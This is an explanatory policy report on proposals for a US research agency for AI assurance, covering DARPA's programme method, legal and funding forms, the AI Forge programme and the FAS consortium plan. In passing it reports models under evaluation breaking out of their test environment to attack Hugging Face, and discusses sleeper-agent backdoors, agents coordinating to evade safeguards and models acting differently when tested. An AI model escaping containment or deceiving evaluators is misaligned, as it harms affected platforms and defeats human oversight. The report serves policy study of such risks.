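# Proposals for a United States research agency for AI assurance

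## What an ARPA-style agency is and what AI assurance means

AI assurance is the work of finding, measuring and managing the ways an artificial intelligence system can fail or be misused, so that people who rely on it have good reason to. Since 2023, several US policy organisations have proposed that the federal government run a dedicated research effort in this field. Their designs range from a consortium inside existing agencies to national programmes costing billions of dollars. Some would have the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, run the work, while others would build something separate. An "ARPA-style" agency is a research funder that copies DARPA's method, in which programme managers on fixed terms choose outside teams and steer them towards a technical goal. DARPA was called ARPA when it began in 1958.

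Assurance needs its own research because engineers can't read and correct a large AI model line by line, as they can ordinary software. The model learns its behaviour from data, and training produces billions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a commentary from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that OpenAI had no faulty line of code to repair afterwards.

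Nearly every proposal mentions two branches of assurance research, interpretability and adversarial robustness. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies false answers, then alter the pattern and see whether the answers change. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone tries to make it fail, for instance by planting a hidden instruction in a web page that an AI assistant will read. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers both branches immature because interpretability techniques at best explain parts of what a model does and no defence yet reliably withstands attack.

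There is less agreement about what else the field includes, so two budgets for "assurance" may fund rather different research. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes the protection of model weights (the trained parameters) against theft and the behaviour of many interacting AI agents. *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (Watney 2023), testimony to the House science committee, groups interpretability with defensive cybersecurity, better benchmarks and machine learning that protects private data.

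Most of these writers support AI assurance as much to encourage adoption as to reduce danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, that leaders will not adopt AI systems they see as unpredictable and Congress will not fund them. Kraprayoon cites a poll in which 32% of Americans trusted AI.

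### How DARPA runs a programme

DARPA operates no laboratories and pays others, mostly companies, to do research. In fiscal year 2020, industry performed 62% of its work by value, universities 18%, and federal laboratories and other government organizations 11%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021).

A programme usually starts with its manager. Applicants for the post must propose a new programme, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, and the proposal must follow the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. Applicants must explain what they are trying to do, without jargon; how people do it today and what limits them; what is new in their approach; who would care if it worked; what it will cost; and what tests would show success midway and at the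 end. A successful applicant gets a two-year term, which DARPA can extend to four.

The manager then develops the idea into a technical goal. DARPA uses small preliminary studies, which it calls seedlings, to move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". The director and deputy director must approve each programme before it starts.

The agency then issues a public call for proposals, and outside teams compete. In one recent call, DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, which works on military hardware, asked for short summaries first and full proposals about two months later, and told applicants to expect multiple awards. Making multiple awards allows several teams to try different approaches to a problem at the same time. The manager may ask other scientists to review the proposals but does not have to. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research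 outside medicine, programme officers generally inherit existing programmes, must convene review panels and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings.

The manager sets milestones before work begins, and continued funding depends on the teams' progress toward them. DARPA typically funds a project for three to five years, long enough to learn whether the idea is feasible. The manager can end an unpromising project early and move the funds elsewhere. The manager has unusual influence, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the office director and the agency's director must agree to any decision to support or terminate a project.

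A successful DARPA project produces a proof of concept, which a military service, another agency or a company then has to develop into a finished product. Many projects never get that far. In 2020 DARPA closed a competition for rapid satellite launches without a winner. Only one of the three qualifying companies had competed in the final event, and it had called off its launch.

Reinhardt (2022) argues in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* that because research is uncertain, whoever designs it should also control the money and be able to redirect it as results come in. An ordinary grant ties spending to what the researcher expected when applying. The managers' short terms add urgency, but they also mean that about a quarter of the managers leave each year. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that this turnover erodes institutional memory and leads to duplicated work, and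 that managers who recruit their own successors keep drawing on the same circle of researchers.

DARPA's size is a useful comparison for the proposed budgets. Congress gave DARPA $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is about 3% of the $144.9 billion in regular military research funding that the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists for the same year. In its financial report for fiscal year 2024, DARPA (2024) counted about 250 government staff, including nearly 100 programme managers, who oversaw about 300 projects. Dividing the 2026 budget by the number of programme managers gives over $40 million a year for each. At that rate, a $250 million assurance effort would equal about six managers' portfolios for a year.

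### Legal forms, authority and money

The proposals use four legal forms. The most durable is an agency that Congress creates by statute. The statute sets out the agency's purpose and powers, and no later administration can abolish the agency without another law.

Departments can also set up a joint office by signing a memorandum of agreement. The memorandum can pool staff and divide tasks, but it cannot create a statutory agency or appropriate money, and a later secretary may lose interest in it. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the innovation-policy organisation that Watney co-founded, proposes a new office, which might or might not be set up by memorandum. The office would lead a $250 million pilot to test AI companies for "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that stays dormant until something triggers it.

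In a consortium, government bodies, companies and universities agree to work on a common programme while each remains a separate organisation. Kraprayoon proposes one that DARPA and the NSF would lead jointly. IFP has proposed another to develop verification technology, which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

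A programme line is money that an existing agency sets aside for one research purpose and spends through its existing staff, without creating a new body. This is the quickest form to start and probably the easiest to cancel.

DARPA does not fit neatly into these categories. The secretary of defense created it by a departmental directive on 7 February 1958. Five days later Congress authorised him to carry out advanced research projects, and in August it authorised facilities for them. An agency can evidently grow strong without a founding statute, though DARPA had early support from a cabinet secretary and Congress.

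Whatever form the agency takes, Congress funds it in two steps. First it passes an authorisation, a law that permits a programme and often caps its spending. Then it passes an appropriation, which provides the money, normally year by year. A programme that is authorised but receives no appropriation has no money to operate. For DARPA, the armed services committees of the House and Senate handle authorisation, and the appropriations committees handle appropriation. Congress can also use an appropriations act to restrict a programme. It did so in 2003 with DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme, a plan to search a vast database for signs of terrorism, after critics attacked it as a threat to privacy.

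The third recurring legal term is other transaction authority, which allows an agency to sign research agreements that are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Because the government's procurement regulations don't apply to these agreements, they can attract companies that would otherwise avoid federal contracting. An agency can use this authority only if Congress has granted it. Congress gave it to DARPA in 1989, then made it permanent and extended it to the whole defense department in 1991. The NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, received it in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Watney told the committee that agencies often hesitate to use the authority creatively unless Congress pushes them to.

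Since 1998, DARPA has also been able to hire scientists directly from outside government, for terms of up to six years and at higher pay than civil service rules allow. Anyone who wants to copy DARPA has to get such powers from Congress or work through an agency that already has them.

Kraprayoon thinks much can be done without a new law. Agencies could start his plan under their present powers by moving 5–10% of existing AI research funds to assurance and security. He concedes that the effort would be smaller at first, and he wants Congress to authorise and fund at least the plan's fellowship by name, so that it survives changes of personnel.

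### Would companies do the research anyway?

The proposals share the economic premise that companies spend too little on assurance research because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. The companies would gain $20 million in total, but none would fund the work alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $4 million while its competitors used the published method for free. The public would also benefit from safer systems without paying for the research. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore calls assurance science a collective good that the market will not supply fast enough.

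In 2023, Watney addressed the question of why public funding was needed when private spending on AI already ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. He said models had become far more capable without equivalent gains in robustness or interpretability because companies naturally put commercial applications ahead of a general understanding of how their models reach decisions. Companies also have reason to publicise the benchmarks on which their own models look best.

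Kraprayoon distinguishes more carefully between the problems companies will fix and those they won't, which makes his version more persuasive. He expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or an autonomous car that crashes. He expects gaps in three places. Basic research into unexpected model behaviour is expensive and brings in little money soon. Defences against theft by foreign states may take years to develop, and companies may fail to coordinate on them without a clear sign of demand. When many AI agents from different owners interact and something goes wrong, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has a strong reason to prevent it. On this version, the premise covers only part of assurance, and a federal programme that funded the rest would subsidise work that companies already had reason to do.

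Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the research is exceptionally hard. This explains slow progress, but it supports public funding only to the extent that uncertain returns deter private investors, since federally funded researchers would face the same problems. The group also says that National Institutes of Health funding for biomedical research increased the number of patents without displacing private investment. The comparison is imperfect because studying an AI model can require permission from the company that owns it, whereas university biologists can usually study cells without a company's permission.

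The premise is weakest here, because an interpretability researcher often does need a company's permission. The leading AI laboratories already fund assurance research, and they hold the most advanced models and the computing power to study them. When Watney told Congress about progress in interpretability, he cited a paper by researchers at Anthropic, one of those laboratories. Kraprayoon himself places much of the critical expertise in universities, start-ups and AI companies, outside the traditional government laboratories. A federal agency with money but no access to the models might fund inferior versions of work the companies already do. Watney, Kraprayoon and Americans for Responsible Innovation do not give a total for what the companies now spend on assurance, so the size of the shortfall is a matter of judgement. Watney does give one partial figure. In 2023 OpenAI opened a $1 million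 grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, which he called orders of magnitude too small to shape research.

The proposers would bargain for access. In Kraprayoon's consortium, companies would contribute computing credits and the use of their models. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their deployment problems, a share of the intellectual property and early access to results. They would keep full commercial rights, and the government could use the results for its own purposes. Agencies could write such terms under other transaction authority. The offer is plausible, since companies need better security to sell to regulated industries, but it conflicts with the proposal's premise. Companies join for benefits that their competitors do not get, and the more of those benefits a consortium provides, the less its research serves everyone.

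Technical arrangements could also ease the access problem. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the government from an academic interpretability group, says that the American AI industry blocks the access such research requires. The group recommends systems like its National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets outside researchers examine a model's internal computations without copying its parameters. Watney backed a national research resource that would give academics computing power on a scale now available only to large companies. Either would make outside research cheaper, but researchers would still need a company's permission to study its closed model.

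Money and access may not be enough. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study of research priorities on which Kraprayoon also worked, attributes slow progress partly to uncertainty about which technical directions to pursue. This supports using the ARPA model, because a programme manager's job is to pick a direction and drop it if it fails. But the same uncertainty can make milestones hard to set. Kraprayoon names secure computing clusters as a case where clear milestones are achievable, and a manager can specify in advance what such a cluster must withstand. For more fundamental questions he turns to fast NSF grants. Researchers have not yet agreed, for example, on what counts as explaining a large model. Until they do, a manager will struggle to write the test that decides whether an interpretability programme keeps its funding.

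## What DARPA, the NSF and CAISI already fund

The federal government already funds some assurance research, which any new agency would add to or duplicate. The programme closest to the proposals is AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF developed with help from CAISI.

AI Forge grew out of one item in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide to the programme for researchers, quotes the item. The White House wanted DARPA to lead a technology development programme with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control. AI control covers techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and for correcting or containing them when they don't. The White House did not specify an amount of funding in the item, and an executive plan cannot appropriate money.

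In January 2026 DARPA's AI Forge programme held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, who agreed on a set of research problems. DARPA launched the programme publicly on 1 June, about ten months after the White House asked for it.

DARPA says in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that companies neglect many problems important to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. This argument is narrower than Americans for Responsible Innovation's case for assurance as a collective good, which applies to hospitals and banks as much as to the armed forces. DARPA also hopes to reduce the technical risk until companies find the research worth funding themselves.

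### How AI Forge selects and pays researchers

DARPA's AI Forge programme pays for university research through a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies. DARPA began recruiting with a request for information, in which an agency asks who could do the work but offers no money. The request closed on 22 June and drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*.

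Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the forum. GovSignals, which runs the forum's website, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals, and each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one research challenge. A Governing Council reads the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day. The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrate its results to the council. DARPA calls these projects "Project Ventures". Riverside Research expects to issue a new call about every six months, and universities that fail in one round can try again.

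AI Forge departs from DARPA's usual method. It has a programme manager, Matthew Marge, but the council selects the teams. Projects last one year instead of three to five, and only US universities and military academies can lead them. Companies can join a team if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres can't take part. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. A professor on a temporary work visa can therefore be a project's technical lead but not its formal head.

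DARPA promises these teams access to the most advanced models and to computing power on the scale that AI companies use. In the first round, the teams had to estimate the computing or model credits they would need from cloud services, separately from the project's main budget. Credits normally buy a model's outputs, and it is unclear whether any company has agreed to let the teams study the inside of a closed model.

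In return, DARPA offers companies more credibility with national security customers, some influence over how AI systems will be verified, and help from university researchers on shared problems. Research teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so no company gets exclusive rights. This avoids the conflict between private benefits and shared research in Kraprayoon's similar consortium, but it also gives each company less reason to contribute. Eight companies attended the workshop, which is a much smaller commitment than opening up a valuable model.

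### The research challenges

The first edition of DARPA's guide contains 15 challenges, five in each field.

| Interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for guidance | Withstand corrupted training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every component of a system came from | Defend against attackers that learn and adapt |
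| Automate explanations for different kinds of user | Build secure enclosures for AI agents | Protect groups of agents when an enemy has subverted some of them |
| Audit an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory | Correct an agent while it is running | Secure models that keep learning after deployment |
| Check scientific results that exceed human expertise | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Create credible benchmarks for robustness |

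The first interpretability challenge is to distinguish cause from correlation. Many current methods show only that a feature is correlated with a model's decision. DARPA wants researchers to identify which internal mechanism caused the decision and predict how it will behave under stress. Operators could then anticipate failures as well as explain them afterwards.

In its challenge on secure enclosures, or sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach and do, DARPA assumes that an AI agent may not be trustworthy. It wants designs that can be proven secure, whereas engineers now rely on good practice. Checking every action before the agent takes it would make the agent too slow, so DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring or sampling the rest. The breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July, several weeks after DARPA published the guide, was a failure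 of this kind of containment.

DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee that training data collected from the whole internet is uncorrupted. An attacker who plants a few altered files can give a model a backdoor, the kind of hidden behaviour that makes it a sleeper agent. The agency asks for training methods that limit the influence of suspect data, and tests that can reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the files that caused it. IFP's proposed pilot would address much the same problem.

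DARPA presents all 15 as open questions, without the numerical targets that its managers often set. In two of them, on predictive tests and robustness benchmarks, it asks researchers to invent the measurements that such targets would require. DARPA considers today's benchmarks a poor basis for milestones because they don't credibly predict how a system will perform in the field, and a capable agent may behave differently once it recognises a test.

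The list covers two of the three areas that Kraprayoon expected companies to neglect: basic research into unexpected behaviour and the interaction of many agents. It omits the third, protecting model weights from theft by foreign states.

The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months. For the second round, described in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, they cut the number of challenges to nine and added a fourth field called AI assurance. They use "assurance" more narrowly than most of the proposals do. The new field has two challenges. One, moved from interpretability, is verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise. The other is justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. The agencies also added a challenge under AI control on AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

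CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had a new name by the time of the second list. The new name appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the proposals use the old one.

Frequent revision lets the agencies respond to new models and incidents, but it suits university research less well. At this pace the agencies will revise the list about twice during a 12-month project, and a team that has spent the year building expertise may find that its challenge is not in the next call.

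### Money and awards

DARPA told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards each year, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. GovSignals reports a lower cap for the first round of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads.

The budget for the whole programme may be $40 million. In a release reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, the Department of War announces a memorandum of understanding with the NSF and lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of joint interest. The department doesn't say which agency will pay or over how many years. If all of it went to projects at the first-round cap, it would pay for about 26. The sum is slightly less than the average DARPA programme manager oversees in a year.

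The memorandum commits the department and the NSF to little. They may pursue joint work as their authorities, priorities and available resources allow. In the same release, the department dedicates $200 million to another shared project, the Programmable Cloud Laboratories, in its multi-year spending plan, starting in fiscal year 2028, but makes no comparable promise for AI Forge.

AI Forge's first call had closed by August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. At that point the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The organisers later promised a schedule for the next round on 23 October. AI Forge is therefore too new to be evidence for or against using a consortium instead of a separate agency.

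### Other programmes

DARPA began an earlier assurance programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), with a call for proposals in June 2024. Its aim is to give mathematical guarantees about what a generative AI model can and can't do. AIQ's researchers must predict how a model will perform on problems other than those it was tested on.

DARPA's 2024 call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, divides the work between teams that develop the mathematics and teams that test it on real models. DARPA will not choose the same organisation for both, so an independent team checks each theory. At the simplest level, the theorists use a model's results on some problems to predict its results on others, and the prediction must fall within 5% of the true value. At the next level, they make predictions about whole classes of problems. At the hardest level, they are given a class of problems, such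 as logical reasoning, and must say which model will do best.

AIQ can have a 5% target because a test score is easier to measure than an explanation of a model's behaviour. DARPA planned two phases of 18 months each and told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025, so the programme would end around January 2028. The longer timetable is a drawback because DARPA chose the open models for the evaluations, such as Llama and Phi-2, in 2024, and the leading systems of 2026 are far more capable. Unless DARPA has updated the list, AIQ may end with guarantees about obsolete models, although sound mathematics should carry over to newer ones.

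The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. It sponsors AI Forge and works with the NIST AI Consortium, which NIST set up under another name in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of the consortium's six task groups is working with IARPA on leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and other weaknesses in language models. The work is meant to let intelligence analysts use such models.

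CAISI mainly tests models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI's agreements with the companies also provide for research. A new agency would have to negotiate the access that CAISI already has.

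### Civilian uses and lasting money

These programmes do not cover most civilian uses of AI. Of the 13 government sponsors of AI Forge that GovSignals lists, only the NSF and CAISI are civilian bodies. The rest are parts of the armed forces, the Department of War or the intelligence community. Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF's assistant director for technology, expects the research to benefit "ultimately, all Americans", and some of it probably will. A hospital could use an open-source method for detecting backdoors as easily as an army could. Benchmarks are harder to transfer. A test of whether an agent separates data at different classification levels would not show how often an AI medical assistant misleads doctors, or whether a benefits office can rely on a model to assess claims.

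Federal programmes for civilian AI concentrate on applying the technology. In 2025 the NSF, Capital One and Intel announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a community hub. R&D World's *NSF invests $100M in AI research institutes* describes work on new materials, molecular design and classroom software. One institute, led by the University of Texas at Austin, includes research on making models more reliable, particularly in health care. NIST has two centres with the non-profit MITRE Corporation, one for manufacturing and one for protecting power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure from cyberattack. Both plan two-year sprints to develop AI agents for industry and get companies to adopt them. Some civilian funding is specifically for assurance, but the sums can be small. In 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on testing and evaluating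 AI.

AI Forge also does not guarantee researchers funding beyond a year. Short awards let the council drop weak ideas quickly, and they suit a field in which the leading models change every few months. They are less suited to building a lasting research community, which DARPA also wants and which depends on training new specialists. A Project Venture can pay a doctoral student's stipend and tuition for 12 months of a degree that usually takes about five years. The university would have to win another award, possibly on a different challenge, or find the money elsewhere to pay for the rest.

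## The FAS proposal for a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF

AI Forge resembles a plan that Kraprayoon published on 10 June 2025, the month before the White House called for the programme. His plan makes the clearest case for funding assurance research through existing agencies rather than a new one. The agencies would agree on research priorities, form a consortium with AI companies and universities, and create a fellowship for early-career researchers.

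### Research priorities

Kraprayoon's first concern is that AI models develop unpredicted abilities as they grow larger. He wants agencies to fund research on scaling, or how a model's behaviour changes with its size, and on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can and will do. The tests would measure, for example, whether a model can deceive people, break into computers or help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. He also wants researchers to study whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

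He would also fund security for the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The defences he lists include strict access controls, constant monitoring, supply chain protection and confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in a sealed area even while working on it.

The remaining priority is AI agents, especially large numbers of them working together. Agents might coordinate without people seeing, or combine their abilities to get around a safeguard that would stop any one of them alone. One agent's mistake might also spread through a whole system. Kraprayoon calls for "agent metrology", the science of measuring how agents behave, including how they learn over time and how they respond to vague instructions.

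He treats evaluation as the main method for understanding AI, so most of the evidence would come from testing models and less from examining their internal workings. His list does not include interpretability as a separate item.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the NSF would write these priorities into the government's national plan for AI research. They would then publish an annual survey of progress and say which problems had become most urgent. Kraprayoon suggests that DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which has experience in AI security, could design secure ways for agents to interact.

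### The consortium and its terms

DARPA and the NSF would jointly lead an AI Assurance and Security R&D Consortium. Under Kraprayoon's proposal, the government would pay for staff and administration and set the strategic direction. Companies would contribute their engineers' expertise, computing credits and access to their models. Universities would provide researchers and facilities for basic research. In return, companies would get early access to results and help with their own deployment problems, and they would share the costs and risks of the research with the government and one another.

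Kraprayoon does not say who would choose the projects. DARPA relies on its managers' judgement and the NSF mainly on review panels, so a joint programme would need to adopt one method or divide the projects between the agencies.

The intellectual-property terms would determine who benefits from the research. If a university team used a company's model to develop a way of detecting backdoors, Kraprayoon's terms would let the company sell the detector and would give the government "unlimited rights for government purposes". That phrase combines "unlimited rights" and "government-purpose rights", which defense contracts usually treat as different levels. Unlimited rights would let an agency publish the detector for anyone to use, while government-purpose rights would let it use the detector and share it with contractors doing government work, but a hospital might have to buy it from the company.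 Reading the phrase as government-purpose rights fits better with the commercial rights he promises companies, but it weakens the claim that the research would be a public good.

If companies refuse to sign a consortium agreement, Kraprayoon suggests a patent pool, in which members can use one another's patented technologies under a single licence instead of negotiating one for each patent. Giving researchers access to the companies' models is the harder problem, and a pool would not solve it. Many useful products of assurance research, such as a set of test questions, may also never be patented.

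### Funding tools for different stages of research

Kraprayoon would choose the funding method based on a technology's maturity. For basic research he recommends the NSF's EAGER and RAPID programmes, which make small grants for untested ideas and urgent work. NSF staff can award these grants without an outside panel. He calls an earlier NSF programme of this kind "wildly effective" because more than 10% of its projects were linked to transformative results. He gives no equivalent rate for ordinary grants, so the figure doesn't show that fast grants work better.

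Kraprayoon recommends focused research organisations for problems with clear technical milestones. These are temporary bodies with a full-time team that builds one tool or dataset, usually something too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. His example is a secure computing cluster for training large AI models. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, two former FAS fellows, advocated such organisations in a 2020 memo.

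A working prototype may still fail to find a buyer, a problem known as the "valley of death". Kraprayoon proposes to solve it with advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets an agreed standard. For example, an agency might promise to buy 1,000 secure servers at a fixed price once a design had passed a specified test. Companies would then have a reason to develop the servers, and the agency would pay nothing if they all failed.

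He also recommends prizes, but does not assign them to a particular stage. A prize rewards a result regardless of method, so it works best when judges can easily tell whether someone has succeeded. Prizes would therefore suit a contest to break into a secure cluster better than one to explain a model's reasoning. DARPA and IARPA would handle riskier projects with national security uses.

Agencies can already use most of these tools. According to Granted AI, a company that tracks funding opportunities, the NSF now runs a programme called X-Labs under other transaction authority and may pay a team up to $50 million a year. If so, the NSF is willing to use flexible agreements for large projects, although the X-Labs call the company describes was for quantum systems.

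### The fellowship and the missing total

The AI Frontier Science Fellowship is the only part of the plan with a stated cost. The NSF would run it for about $40 million a year. One track would support doctoral students and recent PhDs with funding, computing resources and placements in government laboratories. The other would recruit researchers for fixed terms to award and manage fast grants. Those who did well could become programme managers at DARPA or programme officers at the NSF.

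The second track would bring part of DARPA's method into the NSF. Individual researchers could fund early ideas with small grants, so a bad choice would waste little money. The track would also create conflicts of interest. Assurance is a small field, and a young researcher on a fixed term might have to judge proposals from people who could later offer them a job. Kraprayoon does not propose rules for such cases.

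The $40 million covers both the fellows' salaries and the grants they would award, but he doesn't say how it would be split. If half went to grants averaging $200,000, the fellows could award 100 a year. He says the NSF could begin with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million.

Kraprayoon gives no total cost for the consortium and no budget for the prizes, focused research organisations or purchase commitments. The $40 million therefore covers only part of the plan, so comparing it with another proposal's total would make his plan look cheaper than it is.

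### Comparison with AI Forge

DARPA and the NSF now lead a programme with the same basic structure, but the two designs differ in most of the details.

| Feature | Kraprayoon's consortium | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | DARPA and the NSF | DARPA and the NSF, with help from CAISI |
| Purpose | Civilian and national security uses | National security |
| Research | Scaling and evaluations, hardware and infrastructure security, AI agents | Interpretability, AI control, adversarial robustness and, from the second round, assurance |
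| Choice of projects | Not specified | Governing Council |
| Agreements | Other transaction authority | Subcontracts with Riverside Research |
| Rights to results | Shared, with full commercial rights for companies | Permissive open-source licences |
| Review of priorities | Every year | Every six months |
| Training | Separate fellowship | Student and postdoctoral pay within projects |
| Budget | No total | $40 million listed, with no period given |

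The resemblance does not show that Kraprayoon influenced the government, since several groups were recommending similar research at the time. DARPA attributes the research agenda to the AI Action Plan, conversations with the people who wrote it, and the workshop with companies and agencies.

The research overlaps more than the table shows, because AI Forge's challenges also include secure protocols for groups of agents and tests that predict performance in real use.

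The programmes treat intellectual property very differently. DARPA told universities in its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), not to respond if they were unwilling to share intellectual property with the forum's other members. Open licences would let even a company that contributed nothing use the results, but they may not remove every restriction, because a new method can depend on older software that someone else owns. According to GovSignals, AI Forge therefore requires teams to disclose any existing intellectual property they plan to use, including material without an open licence.

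Kraprayoon hoped that other transaction authority would cut delays. Agreements made under this authority can speed up the government's side of a contract, but a university's lawyers may still take months to approve it. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed a subcontract containing federal terms within 30 days of selection, and if not, which terms had caused the delay. For a 12-month project, slow approval could matter as much as the choice of legal authority.

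### The interpretability memo

Kraprayoon wrote his memo through a six-month fellowship on AI safety policy. The same fellowship produced *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, in which the Federation of American Scientists argues separately for studying models' internal workings. It cites an AI industry estimate that understanding these workings reliably could take five to ten years, and a forecast that AI could match people's general abilities as early as 2027. If both are right, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that use them.

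Interpretability could also make models easier to repair. Developers can already edit a model to correct an outdated fact or make it "unlearn" dangerous information, but these changes often damage its performance elsewhere. If researchers knew how the model stored the information, they might be able to change it with fewer side effects. The same knowledge could help them block jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Developers now discover jailbreaks mostly by trial and error.

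Under the memo's proposal, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across departments, would first name interpretability a strategic priority in the national AI research plan. The Office of Management and Budget would then tell agencies to follow the plan when preparing their budgets. DARPA and the NSF would request money for interpretability, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. This process is slower than Kraprayoon's reallocation and can fail at any stage, but it could bring new money from Congress. The memo does not propose a consortium or give a budget.

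Agencies could spend the money on grants, prizes and purchase commitments. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests tax credits for companies that do interpretability research and for businesses that adopt interpretable systems. A tax credit requires less government management than a grant, but it may reward a company for research it would have done anyway.

The second recommendation is for research agreements between federal agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts would help attack a model to find weaknesses relevant to national security (red teaming), and interpretability researchers would try to find and fix the causes. This is a good use of government expertise because companies know less about the methods of foreign intelligence services.

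The third recommendation is that the government favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work. An agency would treat the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost. Suppose one company offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a more interpretable one for $11 million. If the agency valued the extra risk of the opaque system at $2 million, it would choose the second. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for interpretability research themselves.

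Such a preference requires a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the Federation of American Scientists concedes does not exist yet. DARPA warns in its guide to AI Forge that automated tools may produce fluent explanations that do not reflect what a model did. If agencies rewarded convincing explanations before they could check them, companies might compete to produce them whether or not they were accurate. The procurement preference should therefore wait until the research has produced reliable measures of interpretability, although the memo presents it as an interim step.

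### Can reallocated money pay for the research?

Kraprayoon proposes to start by moving 5–10% of existing AI research funds to assurance and security, but he doesn't say how large those funds are or which agencies should contribute. Every $1 billion of AI research funding would yield $50 million to $100 million. If the existing funds totaled $400 million at the 10% rate, or $800 million at the 5% rate, the full fellowship would use up the reallocated money and leave nothing for the consortium.

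He is probably right that agencies can begin without a new law, since DARPA cited no new statute when it announced AI Forge. But sustaining a programme is harder than starting one, and DARPA has yet to show that it can sustain AI Forge.

Reallocation also takes money from other research, and most of it would come from new projects. Suppose an agency's projects last four years and it starts a quarter of them each year. Projects already under way will then take up three quarters of its budget. Unless the agency cancels some of them, moving 10% of its budget will use 40% of the money available for new projects.

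Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the agency gives up. Companies already spend heavily on making models more capable, so the public would lose little if an agency spent less on that work. But federal AI programmes also fund research on new materials, health care and classroom software, some of which companies neglect for the same reasons they neglect assurance. A uniform cut would reduce both kinds of research. Kraprayoon suggests the fellowship pilot could draw on the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which supports students in many sciences. If each student cost $50,000 a year, a $10 million pilot would replace 200 fellowships.

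Agencies could also meet the target without funding any new research. An agency that already spent 6% of its AI budget on cybersecurity could relabel that work as assurance and report compliance. To prevent this, someone would need to define assurance and measure current spending before the reallocation began. Kraprayoon's priorities would help with the definition, but he doesn't propose measuring current spending.

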